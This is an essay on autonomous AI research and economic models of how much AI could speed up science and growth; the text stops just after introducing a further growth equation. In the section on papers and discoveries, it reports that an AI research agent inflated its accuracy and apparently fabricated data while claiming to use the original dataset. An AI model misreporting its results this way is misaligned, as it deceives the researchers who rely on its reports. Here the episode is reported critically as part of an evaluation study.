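# How Autonomous AI Research Would Change the Pace and Structure of Science

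## Tool-aided research, autonomous research, and what counts as progress

In autonomous research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry a project from question to checked result with little or no human direction. In tool-aided research, people choose the questions, direct the work and judge the results, while AI performs some of the tasks. AI use in science today is mostly tool-aided. Ross King, a Cambridge scientist who has built laboratory robots for two decades, finds in his survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that most systems automate a single task and that none yet matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI that supports procedures people have laid down from AI that designs, adapts and validates the procedures itself.

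### One project in two versions

A typical project has six steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the outcome and checking the conclusion. Suppose a biologist wants to know which gene in baker's yeast codes for a certain enzyme. Biochemists believe the enzyme's reaction takes place in yeast, but nobody has found the gene, so they call the enzyme an "orphan". In the tool-aided version, she picks this orphan from several because it bears on a disease-causing fungus her group studies. Software compares the yeast genome with genes of known function in other species and lists candidates, and she chooses three. She designs a test that involves growing strains that each lack one of these genes, with and without certain nutrients, to see which grow poorly. A robot does the pipetting and a program fits the growth curves. She then has to decide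 what a slow-growing strain means, since a second gene with an overlapping function can hide the effect. She checks her answer by purifying the protein and testing it directly.

In the autonomous version, a system with a model of yeast metabolism chooses the enzyme itself. It lists the gaps in the model, ranks them by the value of filling each, and starts with this enzyme. It infers the candidate genes, plans the growth experiments, sends them to the robots, and uses the growth curves to test rival explanations. It then orders the purified-protein test as a check, files the result with its evidence, and moves on to the next gap. People may have set the laboratory's budget and general field, but they learn about the enzyme only if they read the file after the work is done.

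Both versions can use the same robots and reach the same gene. They differ most at the start, where someone decides what is worth asking, and at the end, where someone decides whether the answer holds. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) explains why the first decision is hard to automate. A step is hard to automate if its inputs are poor or scattered, if the search is too large to compute, if it needs elaborate hardware, or if its goal is a matter of judgement. Choosing a question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements, which rarely come in a form a machine can process, and no one can define "important" exactly. Language models have improved a good deal since 2024, but King still finds that AI systems rarely decide for themselves which problems matter.

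Musslick and colleagues also report an argument that people should help make this choice even if machines could make it alone, because it depends on what a society needs. This is compatible with a good deal of autonomy. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine artificial scientists that explore the world without human input, but they still expect people to set the broad directions and allocate resources. For example, a government can steer science by funding malaria research without choosing the experiments.

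### A scale of autonomy

Most real systems fall between the two versions of the yeast project. King sorts them into six levels by how much people intervene.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No scientific autonomy | Calculations, searches or conversions on request | Everything else, from question to conclusion |
| 1. Task autonomy | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
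| 2. Workflow autonomy | Several linked tasks, sometimes with proposals for hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme, select, approve and step in repeatedly |
| 3. Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4. Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
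| 5. Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, runs long programmes | Take no part in the discovery process |

Levels 0 to 2 are tool-aided research. Level 3 is a mixture, because the machine runs the whole experimental loop but does not choose the question. Level 4 is close to autonomous research when it has few review points, and level 5 is fully autonomous research.

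Other papers divide the scale differently. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) has a middle level at which the scientist supplies the direction and the first hypothesis, and an agent carries out set stages of the project before handing back control. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) has a top level called "Pioneer", for a system that needs no people and also outperforms them. That definition combines how independently a system works with how well it works, which King is right to separate. A closed-loop system may make an important discovery while an open-ended one produces trivial or mistaken work, and the owners of a very capable system may supervise it closely for safety or legal reasons.

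Automated AI research includes work by AI in any field, from yeast genetics to number theory. Research by AI on AI itself is a special case because its results can improve the AI systems doing the research. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that speed up AI research make it possible to run faster, more numerous and perhaps more capable AI systems, which speed up the research again. In principle, the growth rate itself could then keep rising. They caution that frictions normally slow such growth long before it runs away, and that nobody knows at what point they would slow AI research.

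The yeast project has no such loop, because finding the gene for one more enzyme leaves the system about as good at finding the next one as it was before. Other fields would gain from better AI researchers, but evidence that AI improves AI quickly does not yet show that it cures diseases quickly.

### From Licklider to research agents

The idea that tool-aided research might be only a stage is as old as the idea of a partnership between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had found that there was plenty of routine work when he recorded his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours making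 six experiments on speech intelligibility comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

Licklider admitted that this was a sample of one. He also observed that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing degree on whether the clerical work was feasible. If other scientists choose the same way, an AI tool that does only clerical work can still change which questions they ask.

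Licklider conceded that machines alone might one day do most intellectual work, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership between people and computers first. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do much militarily significant thinking unaided by 1980, which left about fifteen years to use the partnership. Licklider added that it might be 10 years or 500.

In 2009 Adam, a "robot scientist" that King's group built at Aberystwyth University, carried out the full experimental cycle on the yeast problem described above. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to infer which genes might encode orphan enzymes, devised growth experiments, ran them with laboratory robotics, interpreted the data and repeated the cycle. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its growth data supported most of them. A later literature search found that six already had strong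 evidence, which Adam's database had missed. The University of Cambridge (2009) described the results as simple but new. It also reported that Stephen Oliver and a colleague at Cambridge helped to build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, and that the researchers confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand.

Adam therefore belongs at level 3. King calls it the first machine to make novel discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Musslick and colleagues agree, but King is one of those colleagues, so the claim that Adam was first rests largely on the word of its makers. There is better evidence that the discoveries were real, because they were confirmed manually. Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drug compounds and found that triclosan, a toothpaste ingredient, may act against malaria. King traces today's "self-driving laboratories" to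 Eve. In these laboratories, software selects experiments and robots do much of the physical work, usually to find the best material or molecule rather than to test an explanation.

In the 2020s developers began to use large language models to build research agents, which plan and carry out many research steps in sequence using software or laboratory equipment. The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, went from an idea for a machine-learning experiment through code and analysis to a written paper. Musslick and colleagues put the computing cost at about 15 dollars an article. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a 2025 conference where reviewers who did not know the author accepted three of four papers that an agent named Carl had written with varying amounts of human help. Such agents have a far wider range than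 Adam did, but King points out that most still depend on objectives that people set, and that producing a paper automatically is not the same as having an insight.

### Papers, discoveries and outcomes

Papers are the easiest product of science to count, but the count is a poorer measure of progress once a machine can write one for 15 dollars, because the number of papers can rise without any gain in knowledge. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave a later version of The AI Scientist a dataset containing deliberate noise, so that a perfect score was impossible. According to Undark, the agent reported 95 and sometimes 100 per cent accuracy. It seems at times to have made up data and written that it had used the original dataset. Reviewers had not yet vetted Shah's study when Undark described it.

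A count of discoveries (problems solved, genes identified, new materials made) comes closer to measuring knowledge, but it needs a rule for what to include. Musslick and colleagues count more than 2.2 million novel materials proposed by machine-learning methods, but proposing a material is different from making and measuring it. Discoveries also differ enormously in value, so many small ones may be worth less than a single large one.

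Most people want science to improve outcomes such as years of healthy life or total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital and the usual economic proxy for the level of technology. These outcomes respond slowly and depend on much besides research. A drug candidate has to pass clinical trials, and a new alloy needs a factory and a buyer. The rate of progress is best understood as how fast a specified outcome improves, because a claim that AI will double the speed of science can be true of one measure and false of another.

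### Why each advance takes more researchers

Economists model research with an idea production function, an equation that relates research inputs and existing knowledge to the rate at which new knowledge appears. The flow of new ideas equals the amount of research effort multiplied by the yield of each unit of effort. Existing knowledge can raise the yield by supplying better instruments and methods, or lower it if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. AI could add research effort or raise its yield.

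Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort had risen substantially across various industries, products and firms while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If this pattern holds generally, steady progress needs an ever larger research workforce. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, concludes that a vast supply of artificial researchers would meet that need.

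The finding is disputed. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated two links that the debate often merges, from research inputs to ideas and from ideas to growth. In a 45-year panel of all US firms' patenting, patents per unit of research input rose on average. Firms that patented more also continued to grow more productive, at a fairly steady rate. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* interprets such evidence as a sign that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. If so, adding more researchers, human or artificial, would not ease the main constraint.

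Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms may file them for legal advantage and their value varies widely. The challenge from Fort and colleagues also doesn't undermine the chip example, because chip density is a technical result that Bloom and colleagues could compare directly with the number of researchers. The challenge does weaken the inference from slow growth in the whole economy to a shortage of ideas, and it equally weakens the case for expecting AI to raise productivity simply by multiplying researchers.

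One possible reason for a falling yield is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or specialise more narrowly, in which case projects need larger teams and links between fields may go unnoticed. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected separate research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The hypothesis was already implicit in published work, but no publication had linked fish oil to Raynaud's.

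AI might relieve this burden directly. Musslick and colleagues note that a person can work a few hundred articles into a review, whereas a language model might cover thousands or millions. Tool-aided research would bring only partial relief, because a scientist who must judge the result still has to know the field, and reading the literature is part of how scientists come to know it. In autonomous research, the AI would need that knowledge instead of the scientist, so the time it takes to educate a person would no longer set the pace. In both cases, the easy discoveries that earlier generations made would still be unavailable, although enough additional effort could make up for their loss.

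The choice between the two futures therefore depends partly on whether outcomes, and not only papers, would improve much faster if people stopped choosing and judging each project, or whether experiments, trials and markets would hold them back. It also depends on organisation, since a science in which people set only the grand directions would need other ways to train researchers, divide the work and review results. The remaining question, as open as that of pace, is how much of science might come to depend on results that people can verify but not explain, and how well people could check or use them. Krenn and Champion report that Krenn and two physicists used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing designs. The physicists can verify the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they could not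 say why the designs work.

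## What a model of research tasks says about the possible speed-up

The speed of a research project depends partly on the work that AI does not do. If an AI system plans a chemist's syntheses overnight, she still has to make the compounds, and the project gets shorter only by the time that planning used to take. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a model based on this observation to put numerical limits on how much AI could speed up a field. He took his question from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested discussing the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

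### Research as a set of complementary tasks

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, from framing a question to running an instrument. The tasks are complementary, so excellent work on one cannot fully make up for poor work on another. The effect of AI then depends on three quantities: the automation share, how good machines are at the tasks they perform, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. His idea production function is:

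Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ)

Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular heart disease or productivity in an industry. Ż is how much it improves per unit of time. The term r(j) is the output of task j, and the integral adds up the tasks, which Jones numbers continuously from 0 to 1. The exponent θ (theta), the bottleneck parameter, is negative throughout, and the more negative it is, the more the worst-performed tasks limit the result. Each advance makes the next one easier if the exponent φ (phi) is positive and harder if it is negative. The constant ζ (zeta) sets the overall scale.

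The output of a human task is the amount of labour multiplied by people's productivity. For a machine task, it is the amount of machine time multiplied by the machine's productivity at that task. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory spends a fixed budget on labour and machine time at given prices, dividing it among the tasks to maximise Ż. It uses a machine only where the machine is at least as cost-effective as a person.

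The part in square brackets is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. With θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, in which a very high value can make up for a low one. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the low values. In a public talk, the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones gave the example of a cancer project that has a productivity of one at every task until AI makes half the tasks infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean only rises from one to two, because the other half of the tasks are still a bottleneck.

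### The limit for perfect tools

To apply the model, Jones needs the share of research spending that goes on machines, which he calls s. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so he sets s at one third. He then assumes machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, while people keep all of theirs. With θ = −1, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

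The speed-up of 2.25 is the product of two effects. With θ = −1, the model works as if the tasks were done one after another, each taking a certain time, and in a well-divided budget a task's share of the spending equals its share of the time. Perfect machines therefore remove a third of the time, which makes the work 1.5 times as fast. They also free a third of the budget, which the laboratory spends on the human tasks. Those tasks then get 1.5 times as much labour and go 1.5 times as fast.

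Most of this gain comes long before machines are perfect. In the same example, machines ten times as productive as today's give a speed-up of about 1.7, and machines a hundred times as productive about 2.0. For small improvements, the marginal return to intelligence equals the machine share of spending, so making machines 1 per cent more productive speeds up progress by about a third of 1 per cent. This return shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory spends less and less on the tasks they do.

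This case is the limit of the strictest form of tool-aided research, in which machines get better but never take over another task from people.

### What changes when people hand over tasks

To describe a move towards autonomous research, Jones adds ρ (rho), the fraction of current human tasks that people keep. If machines are infinitely good at everything else, then:

speed-up = [ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

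The expression ρ(1 − s) is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks people would still do. When θ = −1, b is one half, so the speed-up is one divided by the square of that share. If people keep three quarters of their tasks, the share is one half and progress becomes 4 times as fast. If they keep a tenth, the share is one fifteenth and progress becomes 225 times as fast.

Most of the gains therefore come from automating the last tasks. Handing the first quarter of human tasks to machines raises the multiple from 2.25 to 4, while reducing the human share from a fifth of the tasks to a tenth raises it from 56 to 225. If people kept no tasks and machines were perfect at all of them, the multiple would have no limit.

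Autonomy speeds up research far less if the machines are mediocre. Jones also considers machines that take over every human task but have only the average cost advantage over people that machines have now. If machines do half of all research tasks at the start, the speed-up is 2.25, the same as with perfect tools that take over no further tasks. A large speed-up requires machines that are both much better and much more widely used.

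The two futures do not correspond exactly to values of ρ, because ρ reflects the number of tasks but not which tasks they are. A scientist who hands over all the reading, coding and analysis, but still chooses the question and judges the answer, is doing tool-aided research even though ρ is well below one. If choosing, directing and judging took up a quarter of human research work, the ceiling for tool-aided research would be 36. The difference in speed between the two futures thus depends on how much work proper supervision takes, which is an input to the model.

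Jones's results also depend heavily on θ. The table shows the speed-up with infinitely good machines when s is one third. Jones works out the values 2.25, 4 and 225, and the others follow from his formula.

| Human tasks that people keep | θ = −1/2 (weaker bottlenecks) | θ = −1 | θ = −4 (stronger bottlenecks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ρ = 1) | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| Three quarters (ρ = 0.75) | 8 | 4 | 2.4 |
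| Half (ρ = 0.5) | 27 | 9 | 3.9 |
| One tenth (ρ = 0.1) | 3,375 | 225 | 30 |

The model's estimates of the speed-up from perfect tools range only from 1.7 to 3.4, but when people keep a tenth of their tasks, the largest estimate is more than a hundred times the smallest. The model is therefore quite informative about the limits of better tools but much less so about autonomous research, where a modest error in θ changes the estimate greatly.

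### The tenfold threshold

Jones uses the model to test claims about "transformative AI", a term for AI whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution. Economic growth after the industrial revolution was roughly 10 to 20 times as fast as before 1700, so he defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress at least tenfold.

With θ = −1, AI has to take over slightly more than half of current human research tasks to reach that threshold, however good it is. Machines need to be about 100 times as productive as today's if AI does 60 per cent of those tasks, but only about 10 times if it does 80 per cent. The minimum share falls to about 30 per cent if θ is −1/2 and rises to about 76 per cent if θ is −4.

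Amodei has imagined millions of AI systems working in parallel as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Jones's model with θ = −1, these systems could not produce a tenfold acceleration if more than half of what researchers now do has to happen outside the computer, however many or capable they were.

Jones grants that a smaller speed-up could matter greatly. Productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year has transformed living standards since 1870. If AI raised that rate to 2.6 per cent for 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times as high as today's.

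### Instruments and experiments

The 2.25 limit assumes that all machines become infinitely productive. But the third of research spending that does not go on labour pays for buildings, chemicals, electricity, telescopes and particle accelerators as well as computing, and a cleverer AI system does not make those other things infinitely productive. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, and people still perform all of their own, the limit falls to 1.44.

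The same correction has a bigger effect on autonomous research. Jones does not work out this case, but it follows from his assumptions. Half of the non-labour tasks account for a sixth of all spending. If those tasks stay as they are and people still do a tenth of the tasks they do now, the limit on the speed-up is about 18 instead of 225. If people do none, the limit is 36, because laboratories would still have to wait for the equipment.

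This is why Jones expects the speed-up to vary so much between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, almost all the work is thinking, so a sufficiently capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments are a large part of the work, so progress might speed up only modestly even with superhuman AI. Suppose AI can perfect everything in a field except certain experiments and instruments. If these take half of today's spending, the speed-up is at most fourfold, and if they take a twentieth, it is at most 400-fold (both with θ = −1). In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He expects it to help find cancer drugs but not to make the search ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps remain once the shape is known.

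Slow fields can also limit how much the economy as a whole gains from fast ones. A person's health, for example, depends on many organs, and curing one disease does not cure the others. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks limit each field and slow fields limit the total. Another economist, Charles Jones (2026), argues similarly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

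### What the model holds fixed

The limits are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, some of which probably make it too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

In the model, the set of tasks does not change, but in practice new tools create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall observes in a commentary on the paper that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still perform a high share of the important tasks. Checking is also likely to create new work. Even a low error rate can have serious consequences, as in a rocket that is lost if 2 per cent of its parts fail. Where this is so, laboratories will add checks to whatever AI produces, and if people do the checking, ρ falls less than the automation of existing tasks would suggest. AI that could reliably check its own work would remove much of this problem. A simulation that replaced an experiment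 would change the set of tasks in the other direction, by removing a task instead of speeding it up.

Jones also holds the research budget, wages and the price of machines fixed. He argues that fixed prices are reasonable because research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. But funders who saw better returns might well spend more, and in the model doubling the budget doubles progress. His multiples are therefore gains in progress per dollar, and total progress could rise by more than that.

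A less obvious assumption is that money saved on one task can speed up another. This accounts for half of the 2.25 calculation. If a drug trial takes two years whatever the laboratory spends, or if only a few specialists can do a job, the freed money won't speed up the work. If no money can be shifted and θ stays at −1, the limit for perfect tools is 1.5, and the limit when people keep a tenth of their tasks drops from 225 to 15. The large multiples for autonomous research therefore depend on concentrating a whole research budget on the few remaining tasks, which is easier for computing than for clinical trials.

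The multiples also describe only the first effect of better AI, before the outcome has had time to change. The later effect depends on φ. For outcomes measured by their growth rate, such as income per person or the density of computer chips, any φ below one makes the acceleration fade. Bloom and colleagues' evidence that research productivity is falling suggests that φ is below one for both. Suppose φ is zero and research effort otherwise keeps growing at its old steady rate. A one-off speed-up of 2.25 would gradually disappear, leaving the outcome about 2.25 times as high as it would have been, but growing no faster than before. A lasting acceleration would need AI that keeps improving or keeps taking over tasks.

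The model's results depend heavily on θ. The main evidence for its value comes from a 2019 paper by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated a similar production function separately in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ to be negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. However, their estimates come from differences between the people on research projects, not between machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply, which is reasonable, but replacing a weak colleague with a strong one is not obviously like automating the colleague's job.

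His other arguments are less direct. One is Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how the speed of a system depends on the speed of its parts, which corresponds to θ = −1. Another comes from his own field. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Economists' progress in understanding the economy has plainly not sped up by anywhere near as much.

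The example shows that research has bottlenecks, but it does not measure how strong they are. If a task takes 5 per cent of a research budget, making it a million times as productive would only double progress, even with θ = 0, a value at which the model has no ceiling. A small gain from a fast computer may therefore mean only that calculation was a small part of the work. Jones proposes measuring θ directly by splitting a research project into tasks, varying the effort put into each and observing the effect on the result. He also suggests using PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, to estimate the automation share, because its developers divided the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately.

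### Ideas from distant fields

Some economists think the main gain from AI will come from finding combinations of ideas that people would miss. Even 20 ideas can be combined in more than a million ways, so researchers must use judgement to pick the few worth trying, and their judgement is best in areas they know. In his talk, Jones showed results from a study by Hill and colleagues in which papers and patents tended to have less impact the further their creators had moved from their earlier work. This drop in impact was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. An AI system trained on the literature of every field might avoid it.

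Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, start from this kind of search. They divide research into four stages: generating a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. They model scientific productivity as the product of the productivities at the four stages. Any stage can still be a bottleneck, because a very low value at one stage makes the product low. But making one stage ten times as productive makes research as a whole ten times as productive, whereas in Jones's formula with a negative θ, each further improvement adds less.

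The main example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. Exactly one molecule in a huge set will work. Without guidance, the team can only test molecules at random. A generative AI model that has learned from earlier successes proposes candidates that are more likely to work. The expected number of tests is one divided by the chance that a candidate works. If the model raises that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the team needs about 100 tests instead of 10,000.

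A model with a fixed list of tasks does not handle this well. If AI selects the molecules and people run the tests, Jones's approach would treat selection as one task and testing as another, with testing as the bottleneck. But better selection has removed 99 per cent of the testing. One could describe this as a rise in the productivity of testing, though no one is running tests any faster. Similarly, if AI helped a group choose a problem ten times as valuable, every later experiment would be worth ten times as much. In Jones's equation, a larger ζ, which multiplies everything, would represent that better than more output at one task inside the brackets.

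Most of the productivities in the four-stage model are based on probabilities, which cannot exceed one, so better prediction stops helping once nearly every candidate works. The method also suits only some problems. Agrawal and colleagues cite three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: too many combinations to try them all, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Many design problems meet these conditions, but choosing an important question usually does not. Partly for this reason, Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain necessary for the next decade or so, and they expect AI to make scientists more productive without replacing them. This is a premise of their analysis, so it is not evidence that AI will remain a tool for human scientists.

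Jones accepts that AI can be creative in this sense. He compares research to a corridor of closed doors and says that AI can label many of them with little effort, as GNoME, another DeepMind program, did when it proposed large numbers of new materials. But he replies that opening a promising door is usually the beginning of a project, because someone then has to make the material and find out whether it is useful. Which view fits better depends on the field. Better selection can remove the bottleneck where most experiments are failed attempts to find the right candidate, but not where most of the effort goes into proving that one good candidate is safe or works at scale.

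Researchers also might not use AI to combine distant ideas, even if it made doing so easier. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but brings a larger advance and larger profits, which last until a rival produces the next innovation. They assume that AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones. This encourages ambitious research. But AI also helps rivals, and a distant discovery opens up more opportunities for them, so a successful firm has less time to profit from its discovery.

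In the baseline simulation, firms aim for more distant combinations until AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, then start choosing closer ones. Knowledge still grows faster as automation increases, because innovations become more frequent. With other parameter values, the shift to closer combinations begins at about 25 per cent, and the growth of knowledge starts to slow beyond about 70 per cent. The shift depends on the assumption that distant discoveries give rivals more to build on. Without that assumption, more automation always leads firms to aim for more distant combinations. The values in the simulations are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. The pressure to choose closer combinations is also specific to firms that depend on temporary monopolies. A public laboratory that gave an autonomous system the same tools would not have this reason to prefer them.

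## What growth models forecast over the coming decades

Benjamin Jones's task model gives the speed-up for a chosen share of automated tasks, but it does not explain why that share would rise or how long the rise would take. Growth models are meant to explain both. In these models, research produces ideas that make machines more productive. Better machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, including some research tasks. The extra output pays for more research, which improves the machines further. New ideas also tend to become harder to find, which slows this loop.

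### When growth explodes

A single equation shows how the balance between these forces can turn out:

Ẋ = g · X^Φ

X is the level of technology, which starts at 1, and g is its initial growth rate. The exponent Φ (capital phi) is the strength of the loop after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Growth slows over time if Φ is below one and is steady if Φ equals one. If Φ is above one, the growth rate keeps rising, and X becomes infinite after 1/[(Φ − 1)g] years.

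Economists call this last case explosive growth, or a singularity. No real economy can have infinite output, so the equation must stop describing the economy by the date when X would become infinite. An explosion can also be slow. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, X becomes infinite after 50 years if Φ is 2, and after 500 years if Φ is 1.1.

In 2019 the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones used an equation of this kind to examine the mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 prediction that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that whether the equation produces such an explosion depends on one parameter. Aghion, Jones and Jones also modelled automation task by task. They found that bottlenecks may hold growth back while people still do some of the work, but that growth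 can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. They set the path of automation themselves, so their model shows what full automation could do but not when it might happen.

### How much past growth came from automation

Charles Jones, one of those three economists, and Christopher Tonetti have since tried to estimate the timing from history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They begin by asking how much automation contributed to American growth. They apply Benjamin Jones's approach, with its complementary tasks, to the whole economy. They measure the strength of the bottlenecks by σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks, where a lower value means stronger bottlenecks. Their main value of 0.3 assumes stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones's central case, θ = −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

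A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at that point, so switching brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the private business sector, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people.

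They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The sector would have lost 87 per cent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. As in Benjamin Jones's calculations for research, most of the gain came from handing more tasks to machines.

The figure of 87 per cent depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". There are no statistics on which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. On these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

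If the true rate was half that, the machines' estimated advantage in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the reason for thinking that automation drove growth. The result also varies with σ. The lost growth is 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, and a loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put a closely related productivity gap at 5 points or more, compared with 3 in the March draft across the sectors they study. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Their case that automation mattered a great deal is plausible, but the exact share is not well established.

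### Two simulations of the future

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let the economy produce its own ideas. Their idea production function is:

Q̇ = q̄ · R^λ · Q^φ

Q is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of output spent on research, and q̄ sets the scale. In the model, λ (lambda) is 1, so twice the spending yields twice the ideas, and φ is −2, so ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Ideas make machines much more productive but people only very slightly more so. Research uses the same output as everything else, so machines take over research to the same degree as they take over tasks in the economy as a whole.

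In one simulation, the pattern of the whole private business sector continues. In the other, machines in every sector improve as fast as they have in the computer sector.

| | Past pattern continues | Every sector behaves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual productivity gain over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
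| Strength of the loop (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Long-run outcome | A very slow rise towards 19% a year | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the first simulation, people alive today would see little change from present trends. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed at its present rate, even though Φ is just below the threshold for an explosion. Because the population grows by 1 per cent a year, growth climbs towards a high steady rate over more than a century, rather than fading as it does in the simple equation.

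In the second simulation, growth does explode, but bottlenecks in the full model delay the explosion until almost 40 years after the start. The simple equation would put it at about 22 years.

Long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, such as running a kindergarten classroom or calming a confused dementia patient at night. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes in both simulations. But in the simulation where the past pattern continues, the paths with and without full automation look the same for about 75 years, so data from the next few decades could not show which path the economy is on.

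Newer versions have raised the fast forecast more than the slow one. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth rates of 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 per cent on the slow path, up from 2.2, 2.5 and 2.9 in the March draft. On the fast path, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", the rates are 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 per cent, up from 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discussed a later version of the paper in July 2026, dates the 13 per cent rate to 2040.

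Some estimates for the next ten years are similarly low. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They also cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points. As Bazzichi and colleagues note, Acemoglu combined evidence on which tasks AI can affect with estimates of how much it saves on them. This kind of calculation largely leaves out the feedback loop in which research leads to further automation.

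### Three centuries of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a very different forecast from similar materials. They model technology with this equation:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

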